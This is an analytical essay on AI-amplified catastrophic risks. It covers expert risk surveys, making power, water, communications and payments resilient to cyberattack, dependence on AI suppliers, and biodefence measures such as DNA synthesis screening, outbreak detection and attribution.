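With so little history to go on, researchers have turned to expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. 214 participants completed all three rounds.

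The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies continued as they were, and again assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

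For weapons and cyberattacks, the average probability of a catastrophe was 21 percent without new precautions and 12 percent with them. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10 percent without precautions, and none fell below 5 percent even with them.

These numbers do not measure the chance of lasting collapse. A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya would reach the financial threshold, and the world would recover. The category also combines national programmes for autonomous weapons with lone criminals using ordinary AI tools. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists with no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The answers predate the AI models of 2026, which might have made the experts more worried.

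The survey is even less informative about compounding. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely several catastrophes were to happen together, and they note that the outcomes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If one common cause produced all 18, the chance would be only 10 percent, but all 18 would happen at once. The individual ratings would be the same in both cases. They would also leave out the interaction effect. An expert who knows how much damage a cyberattack and an epidemic would each do still has to judge how much worse they would be together.

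### Estimating events that have never occurred

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make such judgements more carefully. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies only on history assumes that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Anyone who treats the largest losses Johansmeyer reports as an upper limit makes this mistake.

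Under their proposal, one team writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The organisers publish the results, update them with any real events, and repeat the process. Insurers in the United States already do part of this for terrorism. As part of a federal programme, they estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks of a kind that has never happened.

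Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to stay independent. Independence helps because a vivid story tends to feel more probable as its author adds details, although every added detail makes it less probable. An underwriter with no stake in the story is better placed to notice this. Someone could put Kasirzadeh's seven links through this process one at a time. The underwriters would still lack data on most of the links, so their figures would be informed guesses. Writing more scenarios also would not guarantee that the worst possibility is among them.

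The mathematics would also need changing before it could deal with compounding. Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula for the total loss X up to time t:

$$X(t) = Z_1 + Z_2 + \dots + Z_{N(t)}$$

N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the losses are independent of each other and of how many events occur, so the fifth attack in a month does as much damage on average as the first. The fuller model likewise adds up the losses from different categories of risk, and adding losses this way sets the interaction effect to zero.

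The procedure could still measure the interaction effect. The writers would prepare three scenarios, with a cyberattack, an outbreak, and both together, and different underwriters would estimate the losses from each. Subtracting the first two estimates from the third gives the interaction effect. In the invented city, perfect estimates would be 20 deaths from the ransomware, 50 from the outbreak, and 130 from both together, so the interaction effect would be 60 deaths. If real underwriters were off by up to 30 percent on the last figure alone, their estimate of the interaction effect could be anywhere from 21 to 99 deaths.

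## Keeping power, water, communications and payments running

Companies that run power grids, water supplies, phone networks and payment systems can reduce the harm from overlapping attacks without first settling how likely those attacks are. They can make more attacks fail, stop a failure from reaching other services, repair damage sooner, or help dependent services hold out for longer. A rough formula shows what each is worth. For a phone network that depends on a power company, the expected hours without service in a year are

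$$H = r \times s \times c \times \max(0,\; T - B)$$

Here r is the number of serious attacks on the power company each year, s the share that succeed, c the share of successes that cut off the phone network, T the hours until power returns, and B the hours the network's batteries last. If there are 20 attacks a year, a tenth succeed, and half of those cut off the phone network, then the network loses power once a year. With a 30-hour repair and 10 hours of battery, it is down for 20 hours a year. Halving s or c cuts that to 10 hours, and so does doubling the battery life. Halving the repair time cuts it to 5, because the batteries then cover most of each outage. Faster repair also makes it less likely that a second attack hits before the damage from the first is repaired, an effect the formula leaves out.

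### Finding flaws before attackers do

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly, so they could fix important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

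Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November 2, Anthropic's public ledger listed 5,276 confirmed and distinct flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 217, or about 4 percent. Since September, the ledger had gained 4,613 findings but only 15 fixes. Checking reports also takes up maintainers' time. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

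The figure of 217 understates what the project has achieved, because Anthropic's dashboard covers open-source software and Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in its own code. The dashboard may also be incomplete, since the security company VulnCheck could not reconcile it in September with a claim of 421 fixes. But more complete records could not close a gap of thousands. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying and repairing flaws, and somebody has to pay for that work.

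Early access also leaves most organisations out. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, including power, water and communications companies, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the programme's 200 partners would be one in a thousand. Many more organisations benefit indirectly when their software suppliers are partners. OpenAI's trusted access for approved security users is most useful to organisations that already employ security staff.

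The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, reports that just over 100 had contacted a new free cybersecurity help centre in its first three months. A separate scheme to protect rural systems depends on charitable grants, and its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in, according to Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*. But federal help has been shrinking. CISA ended six free assessments for infrastructure operators in September, which an industry group blamed on budget cuts (Geller, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*).

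### Quick repairs and bad repairs

Testing a repair before installing it prevents outages but leaves the flaw open in the meantime. If an untested repair has a chance q of causing an outage of O days, and attackers have a daily chance h of using the flaw to cause A days of disruption, testing is worth a delay of at most

$$d = \frac{q\,O}{h\,A}$$

days, even if the tests catch every fault. With a 2 percent chance of a one-day outage, and a 0.1 percent daily chance of a 20-day disruption, the limit is one day. If AI raises the daily chance of attack to 0.5 percent, the limit falls to about five hours. For a power station's control computer that outsiders can hardly reach, h might be 0.001 percent and a bad repair might stop the plant for ten days. The limit is then 1,000 days, and the operator can wait for the next planned shutdown. A single deadline for every machine would therefore be too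 slow for some and reckless for others.

Staged updates ease the conflict. A supplier sends the repair to a small group of machines, watches for trouble, and then sends it to larger groups. CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to all of its customers' running machines and withdrew it after 78 minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent it to one machine in a hundred first and stopped there, the update would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

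The first group of machines to receive a repair has to be large and varied enough to reveal any fault in it. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a random group of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one affected machine, and a group of 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. Waiting an hour between stages would also miss a fault that appears only when a machine restarts, as happened at the National Security Agency. Meanwhile, the machines still waiting for the repair are exposed to attackers who have studied it.

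### Running cut off from other networks

Much of the equipment in water systems has security flaws that will never be fixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, also reports that hundreds of water controllers are open to the internet, and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising. Operators can still disconnect these controllers from the internet.

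In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare critical infrastructure operators to isolate their whole control network in a crisis. CISA asks them to plan for a case in which they cannot trust phone networks, the internet or their suppliers, and attackers already have access to the control network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Operators should be able to continue in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports.

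On July 28, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a more detailed guide with CISA and other partners. Under this guide, an operator first identifies the smallest set of systems it needs, then identifies customers such as military sites and other essential services, and how much power or water they must receive. It then maps every connection to the systems it needs and gives them their own switches, servers and communications lines. Many control networks depend on the office network for logins, clocks or backups, and would stop working soon after being disconnected from it.

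The guide gives the example of a fictitious electricity company that cuts its links in stages. The company ends remote access for staff at home, then for staff in the office. Next it cuts all links between its office and control networks, then the less important links to other companies' control systems, and finally all remaining links. It decides in advance what will trigger each stage and keeps the plan on paper. The guide recommends testing all vital systems together, since testing them one at a time can miss something they share.

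CISA (2026) calls physical isolation the most "risk-effective" option, but it has drawbacks. Isolated machines miss repairs, outside security staff cannot monitor them, and people carry data in on portable drives that may be infected. Isolation does not remove an intruder who is already inside. It also stops companies from exchanging the measurements that helped controllers prevent overloads in the simulations of the Polish grid. An operator that disconnects too early may cause some of the disruption the attacker wanted.

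Separating control systems from business networks can also fail to keep a service running if the operator hasn't practised it. In 2021, ransomware hit the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days, partly because it feared the intruders might reach the controls, and drivers emptied filling stations.

Isolating systems usually means running more of them by hand, and the best evidence that this works comes from Ukraine. After hackers opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations in 2015, crews drove out and closed them manually. Customers had power again within about six hours, although the companies' control systems still had problems months later. The crews knew how to do this because their older equipment still needed people to operate it.

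Manual operation also requires enough trained staff. If one person can look after four pumping stations, a company with 40 stations needs ten people on each of three daily shifts, or 30 in total. A company with 34 trained staff can manage this, but an outbreak that keeps 15 percent of them at home would leave it with only 29.

In July 2026, a coordinated cyberattack targeted more than 30 Minnesota water systems over two days. *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'* (Vicens, 2026) reported that the state knew of no city asking residents to change how they used water. Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems and said all were operating safely (Associated Press, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, 2026). These outcomes are encouraging, but they could reflect well-separated systems, skilled manual work, or attackers who never tried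 to stop the pumps.

### Dividing the grid and duplicating suppliers

A power grid can limit a cascade by splitting into areas that supply themselves. Each area has to match supply and demand almost instantly. One that generates 800 megawatts and uses 1,000 must disconnect a fifth of its demand within seconds or it will lose power too. Areas therefore need local power stations or batteries, automatic switches, and a plan for whom to cut off. This equipment sits idle most of the time, and if the grid splits unnecessarily, areas can no longer draw power from their neighbours. Demand from data centres could help to pay for the equipment. Krejsa argues in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future* that the energy industry should use the AI building boom to protect the grid from attack as well as to expand it.

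A company can back up a service it buys with a second supplier, but this only helps if both suppliers don't fail at the same time. If each has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given month and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.04 percent of months. If a tenth of each supplier's failures come from a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud company they both use, both fail in about 0.23 percent of months, nearly six times as often.

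In July 2022, a faulty change to the core network of Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, cut off more than 12 million customers. Debit payments failed across the country because Interac, which runs them, relied on Rogers. Interac later added another supplier. A second supplier costs money, requires staff to know two systems, and gives attackers another way in. It helps only if the company regularly sends real work through it, because otherwise nobody knows whether it can handle the load.

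In its new strategic plan, CISA promises guidance on dependence on outside suppliers (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). This guidance will help only companies that can find out whom their suppliers depend on, and suppliers often treat this as confidential.

### Restoring service sooner

Copies of data and software shorten recovery if attackers cannot reach them. The shipping company Maersk had about 150 copies of the directory that controlled its logins, all normally kept online. NotPetya destroyed every one except a copy in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. Offline copies avoid this, but they can contain the intruder's software if it arrived before the copy was made. The attackers in Ireland waited eight weeks after breaking in before they struck. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore advises operators to be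 able to rebuild from trusted offline sources, including clean copies of the original software.

Only a timed test shows how long restoration takes. At one gigabyte a second, copying back 200 terabytes takes 56 hours, before anyone has checked that the systems work, so a company that promised its customers a one-day recovery would miss it by more than a day. Tests take staff time and can themselves interrupt service, so companies tend to restore a few files and call the test a success. After the November outages, an alliance of infrastructure operators told chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test response and recovery (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*).

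A grid that has gone completely dark is hard to restart because most power stations need electricity to start. A few, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines, can start alone. They energise a line to a larger station, which then starts, and operators reconnect customers in small blocks to keep demand from exceeding supply. After the Iberian blackout, Portugal restarted from two such plants, while Spain also had help from France and Morocco. This method can fail if whatever caused the blackout also affects the starting plants. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, which brought the grid within minutes of collapse, most of the plants that Texas relied on for a restart had outages or other failures.

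Large transformers, which raise and lower voltage, can take the longest to replace. They weigh up to several hundred tonnes, manufacturers usually build them to order, and delivery can take two years or more. If a company loses an average of one a year to ordinary faults and waits two years for each replacement, it has an average of two on order. By the Poisson formula, five spares would be enough 98 percent of the time. An attack that destroyed eight at once would use all five and leave three gaps for up to two years. Spares cost several million dollars each, so companies have a good reason to share them rather than each keep their own idle, but a spare of the wrong voltage is useless. Some damaged transformers can be repaired. Gunmen hit 17 at a Californian substation in 2013, and the company rerouted power and repaired them in about a month.

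This work goes faster when people can talk to one another. The Canadian failure took longer to diagnose because Rogers's engineers depended on the failed network to reach their equipment and to make many of their calls. Radios, satellite phones and phones on a rival network cost much less than a spare transformer. They fail for ordinary reasons, such as flat batteries and phone lists stored only on a computer.

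### Holding out for longer

Stored fuel, water and battery power help regardless of what caused an outage, but they need resupply, and in a wide blackout everyone needs it at once. If 50 sites each have enough fuel for 20 hours, together they need 60 deliveries a day. A tanker that can make 12 deliveries a day can keep only ten sites running, so the 50 sites need five tankers, even if each site has a contract that promises it priority. The Australian guide warns of this competition for fuel and chemicals, and also for suppliers' staff and incident responders. Larger tanks reduce the number of deliveries, but diesel deteriorates with age. Generators also often fail to start if nobody runs them.

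Cash is a store of the same kind, since it lets people buy food when card networks are down. People need to have it before an outage, because cash machines need power and a connection. The Dutch central bank advises households to keep €70 for each adult and €30 for each child, which it expects to cover about three days. Shops also need change, staff who can add up a bill without the till, and a way to store the takings safely.

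Card payments can work offline too. The terminal checks the card, records the purchase and sends it to the bank once the connection returns. Until then, the bank or the shop bears the risk that the customer doesn't have the money, so it limits the size of each purchase. If the limit is €50 and one payment in 100 is bad, the average loss is at most 50 cents per purchase, a small cost for keeping a supermarket open. The share of bad payments would rise as people noticed that nobody was checking balances. Sweden's central bank set July 2026 as the target for offline card payments for essential goods such as food, medicine and fuel. Terminals stop when their batteries run out, and neither cash nor stored card payments would get wages or benefits to people in a failure that lasted weeks.

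### Depending on AI suppliers

As essential services adopt AI, they acquire another supplier that can fail. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed infrastructure providers to build AI into their daily operations, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI adoption is outrunning the ability to manage its risks. AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications, while the data centres that run it need power, water and communications themselves. This kind of two-way dependence made the paired networks in Buldyrev and colleagues' model collapse suddenly. The danger would be greatest after a blackout, when operators might need a remote AI system to plan the restart while its data centre was waiting for power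 from the same grid.

A few companies supply most AI and cloud computing, and Pendleton and colleagues point to several large cloud outages as a warning. Two power companies that have never shared equipment could now fail in the same hour because both use the same model. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which leaves fewer people able to step in or reverse a decision. Ukraine's crews could restore power by hand because the power companies still employed them.

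The paper recommends adapting established practices for introducing risky technology, and urges federal and state governments and companies to begin now, before the systems become too expensive to change. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and acquired security problems they still have. The comparison is persuasive about timing, since separation is far cheaper to design in than to add later. It is less useful for judging the size of today's danger, because most utilities ran without these models a few years ago and many of the staff who did so still work there. A utility can preserve that experience by running without AI for a day several times a year. It could also keep a second model from another company, though both models would fail together if they ran in the same data centre.

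Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that the government treat AI infrastructure as a separate critical sector, arguing that existing rules do not manage risks across the whole sector. CISA's plan for the years to 2030 mentions AI only briefly.

### Which measures help most widely

The table shows how many of five kinds of failure each measure helps with: ransomware in office computers, an intruder in the control systems, damaged cables or equipment, a faulty update, and the loss of an outside supplier.

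| Measure | Failures it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fuel, water, battery power and cash | 5 | Runs out |
| Independent communications | 5 | Speeds up repair but restores nothing itself |
| Practised manual operation | 4 | Needs many trained staff |
| Separated control networks | 3 | Isolated systems miss repairs |
| Offline backups with timed tests | 3 | Cannot replace broken equipment |
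| Self-supplied grid areas and restart plants | 3 | Useful only for power failures |
| Early access to models, with quick repair | 2 | Benefits organisations with security staff |
| Second supplier | 2 | May share the first one's weakness |
| Staged updates | 1 | Slow faults pass unnoticed |
| Spare transformers | 1 | Too few for a large attack |

The counts depend on judgement. Early access, for instance, scores 2 because it helps against ransomware and intruders, but it would score 3 if suppliers used the models to secure their own services. Adding an outbreak as a sixth kind of failure would count against manual operation, which needs the most staff. The ranking also treats all five failures as equally likely and equally bad. Staged updates rank near the bottom, yet they are cheap and could have prevented most of the CrowdStrike outage. A spare transformer helps with only one kind of failure,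 but without it a town might wait two years for a reliable power supply. A water company with a small budget should probably start with fuel, radios and a day of manual practice, and leave transformers to the power companies and governments that can share the cost.

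## Detecting and containing a biological attack

Stored fuel and radios can keep a hospital open through a blackout, but they do not stop a disease from spreading. Defences against a biological attack start before the attacker has obtained any material and continue until the last contaminated building reopens. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Belfer Center report, President Biden's former homeland security adviser Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall sets out a plan for building these defences in the United States. She groups them under prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and resilience. The report argues that together they would also deter attacks, but this is harder to establish than their ability to save lives.

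### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from a supplier, which makes the sequence they order. A supplier that screens orders compares each one with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening makes dangerous DNA harder to obtain, no matter how much an attacker learns from AI.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy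 also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and it does not bind privately funded buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. The Senate's bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, went to committee in January. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version.

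The European Union has no binding screening requirement yet. The European Commission included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers first debated the act in June, and *European Biotech Act*, on the legislative tracker BILL, lists it as still at first reading in the European Parliament.

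Britain relies on voluntary screening guidance from 2024. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, says ministers aim to decide within a year whether to make the guidance legally binding. *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star in August, said they were considering legislation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that if suppliers had to screen to sell in the United States, many foreign ones would do so for commercial reasons.

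*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and for 90 percent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If a dangerous order had an 80 percent chance of reaching a supplier that screens, and that supplier had a 90 percent chance of recognising it, screening would stop 72 percent of such orders. The true figure could be lower because attackers may seek out suppliers that screen poorly or not at all.

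According to an article in Lawfare, lists of known pathogens are a poor guide to proteins newly designed by AI. Sherwood-Randall therefore recommends screening sequences for what they are likely to do. The report also recommends requiring developers of advanced AI models to test them for biological risks before release and to report incidents afterwards.

### Noticing an outbreak

People shed many viruses before they see a doctor, so sewage can reveal an outbreak early. Laboratories can test sewage for particular pathogens or use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can therefore find a pathogen nobody was looking for.

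The UK government reports that Britain now samples wastewater at 31 sites and tests it for 12 priority pathogens. A network of 18 NHS sites is introducing metagenomic tests for patients with severe respiratory illness. These tests take seven hours on average to produce a diagnosis, while standard tests take two to three days. Last winter, a national platform that collects hospital results found a microbe suspected of causing disease in over 90 percent of about 900 samples.

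The American wastewater monitoring system is much larger and covered about 40 percent of the population in 2024. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also collects wastewater and nasal swabs at airports, according to Federal Times' *The best way to counter bad artificial intelligence is using good AI* (2024). But Sherwood-Randall says in *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI* that existing American systems screen for pathogens on a list and are not built to detect synthetic ones.

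The Belfer report proposes setting legal requirements for the coverage and speed of detection, expanding metagenomic sequencing, and creating a trust fund that releases money automatically in an emergency. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says AI can sort the large amount of data this sequencing produces faster and more cheaply than earlier methods.

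A hypothetical outbreak shows how sequencing samples from more patients speeds up detection. In a city of a million people, infections double every four days, and 2 percent of those infected reach hospital ten days after infection. If hospitals sequence samples from one in ten of these patients, they can expect to first detect the disease when about 2,800 people have caught it. Sequencing samples from half of the patients would lower that number to about 570.

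In a city of one million people where infections double about every four days, wastewater tests that work once one person in 1,000 has been infected could detect the disease at 1,000 infections. But if the city takes samples weekly, the average wait for the next sample is 3.5 days. If analysis takes another three days, there are about 3,100 infections by the time the result arrives. Daily sampling would cut this to about 1,800. Whether wastewater testing or hospitals detect an outbreak first depends on the disease, and hospitals have the advantage when it quickly makes people ill enough to be admitted.

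### Protection before anyone identifies the disease

Filters remove airborne particles whatever organism they carry, so officials can hand out respirators and clean indoor air before anyone has identified the disease or developed a test for it. They can also ask people with symptoms to stay at home at that stage.

These measures do the most good early because their effect multiplies with each round of infection. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to 243 new cases in the fifth round. If the measures halve transmission, each person infects 1.5 others, and the fifth round has about eight new cases. The outbreak is still growing, but health workers have far fewer contacts to trace when a test becomes available.

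A disposable N95 respirator filters out at least 95 percent of test particles. Some air leaks around the edges, so American workplace guidance assumes that a well-fitted one cuts the particles its wearer inhales to a tenth. In early 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, less than 1 percent of the 3.5 billion that officials estimated a severe year-long pandemic could require. The country had enough smallpox vaccine for everyone, but that vaccine protects against only one disease.

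Reusable respirators, which have a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters, make a large stockpile more practical. A million workers who each used two disposable respirators a day would need 240 million over 120 days, or one million reusable ones plus spare filters. Staff need to clean reusable respirators and check their fit, and wearing one can make speech harder to understand. *Biosecurity and AI risks and opportunities* recommends stockpiling better protective equipment for essential workers. Those workers should include people outside health care, since a water company that needs 30 trained operators to run its pumps by hand could not keep them running if many of the operators were ill.

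For cleaner air, a standard model gives the chance of infection in a shared room as

$$P = 1 - e^{-D}$$

where D is the average infectious dose each person inhales. In a room where the air mixes well, D is roughly inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If an afternoon in a room with two air changes an hour carries a 30 percent risk, raising the supply to six cuts D to a third and the risk to 11 percent. The CDC recommends at least five. People talking face to face benefit less, and air filters do nothing about diseases that spread through food or touch.

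Governments have to buy this equipment in advance. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) point out in *Biosecurity Strategy* that physical defences do not improve as fast as computing does, while the AI tools available to attackers might.

### Tests, treatments and vaccines

Once scientists have a pathogen's genome, they can design a laboratory test within days. They published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and the World Health Organization posted a test protocol two days later. Cheap test cards that can be read without a machine took longer, and the United States first authorised one in late August.

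Early in an outbreak, such tests work best among close contacts of known cases. If a test detects 80 percent of infections and wrongly flags 1 percent of uninfected people, only about 7 percent of its positive results are correct when one person in 1,000 is infected. Among close contacts, perhaps one in ten of whom is infected, about 90 percent are correct.

Vaccines take much longer. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published, and took another eight months to give three quarters of adults two doses. Governments and companies now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that would be too slow without other measures to slow the spread. Infections that kept doubling every four days would multiply more than 30 million times in 100 days, so the disease would run out of people to infect before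 the vaccine was ready. If other measures stretched the doubling time to 20 days, infections would multiply 32 times over the same period.

Sherwood-Randall recommends saving time by developing prototype vaccines for the most worrying virus families and setting up standing arrangements for clinical trials at major hospitals. The report also proposes a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, modelled on the scheme under which US airlines commit aircraft to the military. It recommends reducing dependence on China for drug ingredients, since a vaccine design is of little use to a country that cannot obtain the materials.

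Attacks with bacteria call for different measures. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American officials recommended 60 days of antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have inhaled spores. The drugs already existed, so nobody had to wait for a new one. But anthrax spores survive for years, and a Washington postal centre that had handled the letters stayed closed for 26 months while contractors cleaned it.

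### Whether AI-designed viruses need different defences

Kaelber, a virologist at Rutgers University, argues that AI adds to the biological threat but does not expect it to produce an unstoppable "supervirus". AI design tools already outperform experts at some tasks and let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. But they cannot invent a virus from scratch, and an attacker still needs access to the biology supply chain. Kaelber concludes that the near-term danger resembles that of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, so defence depends mainly on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI.

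Kaelber also expects restrictions on leading chatbots to delay biological threats less than cyberattacks, because the most important tools for designing viruses are specialised models. If so, chatbot refusals would not stop most attackers, which makes screening and outbreak response more important.

In the conversation with Goldsmith, Sherwood-Randall cites 16 new, working viruses that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute had made with AI. These viruses infect bacteria, and the researchers used a well-studied virus as their template, so the result fits Kaelber's claim about the present. It is still a poor basis for confidence about the next few years.

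The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2026) raises a stronger objection in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, where he argues that medical defences which work against natural evolution "will fail miserably against a competent attacker" who can plan around them. Kaelber accepts that AI can help people make viruses that evade existing drugs, so they disagree mainly about how far preparations for known diseases would still help. These preparations would help with much of the response, including hospital beds, contact tracing and factories that can switch to a new vaccine. Esvelt's objection applies most strongly to stocks of a particular drug or vaccine, and it is a good reason to spend more on respirators and clean air, whose protection does not depend on a virus's genes.

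### Working through a cyberattack or power cut

If an unopposed outbreak would kill 100,000 people, and each of five defences prevents half of the remaining deaths, about 3,100 people die. If a cyberattack disables two of the defences, 12,500 die. The table shows how each defence would fare.

| Defence | During a cyberattack | During a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Suppliers can hold orders until the software works | Synthesis stops as well |
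| Wastewater and sequencing | Staff can still collect samples, but results may not reach anyone | Laboratories need generators |
| Respirators | Still work, if staff can find the stock without a computer | Still work |
| Filtered indoor air | Mostly keeps working | Stops, though open windows help |
| Test cards | Still work, with results on paper | Still work |
| Laboratory tests | Some machines can work alone and print results | Machines need backup power |
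| Vaccines | Booking and records move to paper | Cold storage lasts a limited time |

If screening software fails, holding DNA orders is the safe choice, but it delays researchers who need DNA to develop a test or vaccine, so suppliers need a backup for the software. Vaccines vary in how long they last once a freezer fails. The Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine at first had to be stored at about −70°C, and a clinic whose freezer failed had five days to use its doses after moving them to an ordinary refrigerator.

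Hospitals can prepare for the loss of their computers by saving a nightly copy of each patient's medicines and allergies on a few battery-powered laptops. They also need printed request forms, a printed phone list, and patient numbers that staff can later match to the electronic records. Local laboratories need enough supplies to run essential tests without sending samples away.

Working on paper is slow, so hospitals must decide in advance which work to do first. If a laboratory runs 2,000 tests a day and each result takes three minutes to write out and deliver, staff need 100 extra hours a day. Limiting the work to the 400 most urgent tests reduces this to 20 hours. But a test that would identify an unusual infection may not change the patient's treatment, so staff could drop it just when public health officials need it. A few such tests should stay on the list, and doctors should report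 unexplained clusters of illness by telephone. During the Irish cyberattack, regional offices managed to record outbreaks by hand every day.

Attackers could also alter data instead of blocking access to it. The UK government warns that they could corrupt the data used to train biological AI models, or interfere with automated laboratory equipment. In the United States, biotechnology has no critical infrastructure designation of its own. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) describes a September bill that would direct the country's cybersecurity agency to protect biotechnology anyway, while Sherwood-Randall recommends a formal designation.

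### Attribution and deterrence

Attribution means finding out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. It does little to help treatment in the first days, but it can help prevent another attack. An American intelligence programme called FELIX has developed AI that can distinguish engineered organisms from natural ones. The Belfer report proposes turning FELIX into a permanent service, with a reference library of the traces that different laboratories leave in their work.

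Evidence of engineering does not by itself identify the culprit. The FBI took more than eight years to close its investigation of the anthrax letters. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in February 2024. Britain and four other European countries have since concluded that Russia poisoned him with a toxin, a finding the UK government lists among its achievements of the year to July 2026. According to Esvelt, the Soviet Union concealed a 1971 smallpox outbreak in Aralsk for decades, and researchers only later linked it to a weapons test.

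Sherwood-Randall's case for deterrence is that adversaries will see less point in attacking a country that can contain the damage and identify them. In a simple version of the argument, an adversary attacks if

$$pV > C + aR$$

In a simple model of deterrence, a state attacks if pV > C + aR, where p is the chance that the attack achieves its aim, V is the value of that aim to the attacker, C is the cost of the attack, a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and R is the harm from retaliation. If V and R are both 100, C is 5 and a is 40 percent, then C + aR is 45. The state therefore attacks if p is 60 percent, but not if better defences cut p to 40 percent. Better attribution could also prevent the attack by raising a.

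For a group that wants mass death and does not fear retaliation, R is close to zero. Against the same defences, its expected gain from an attack is 40 and its expected loss is 5, so it still attacks. It would give up only if its chance of success fell below 5 percent or if it preferred another weapon. Most terrorist groups avoid methods that often fail, so strong defences might push them towards guns and bombs. Aum Shinrikyo, however, kept trying after repeated failures.

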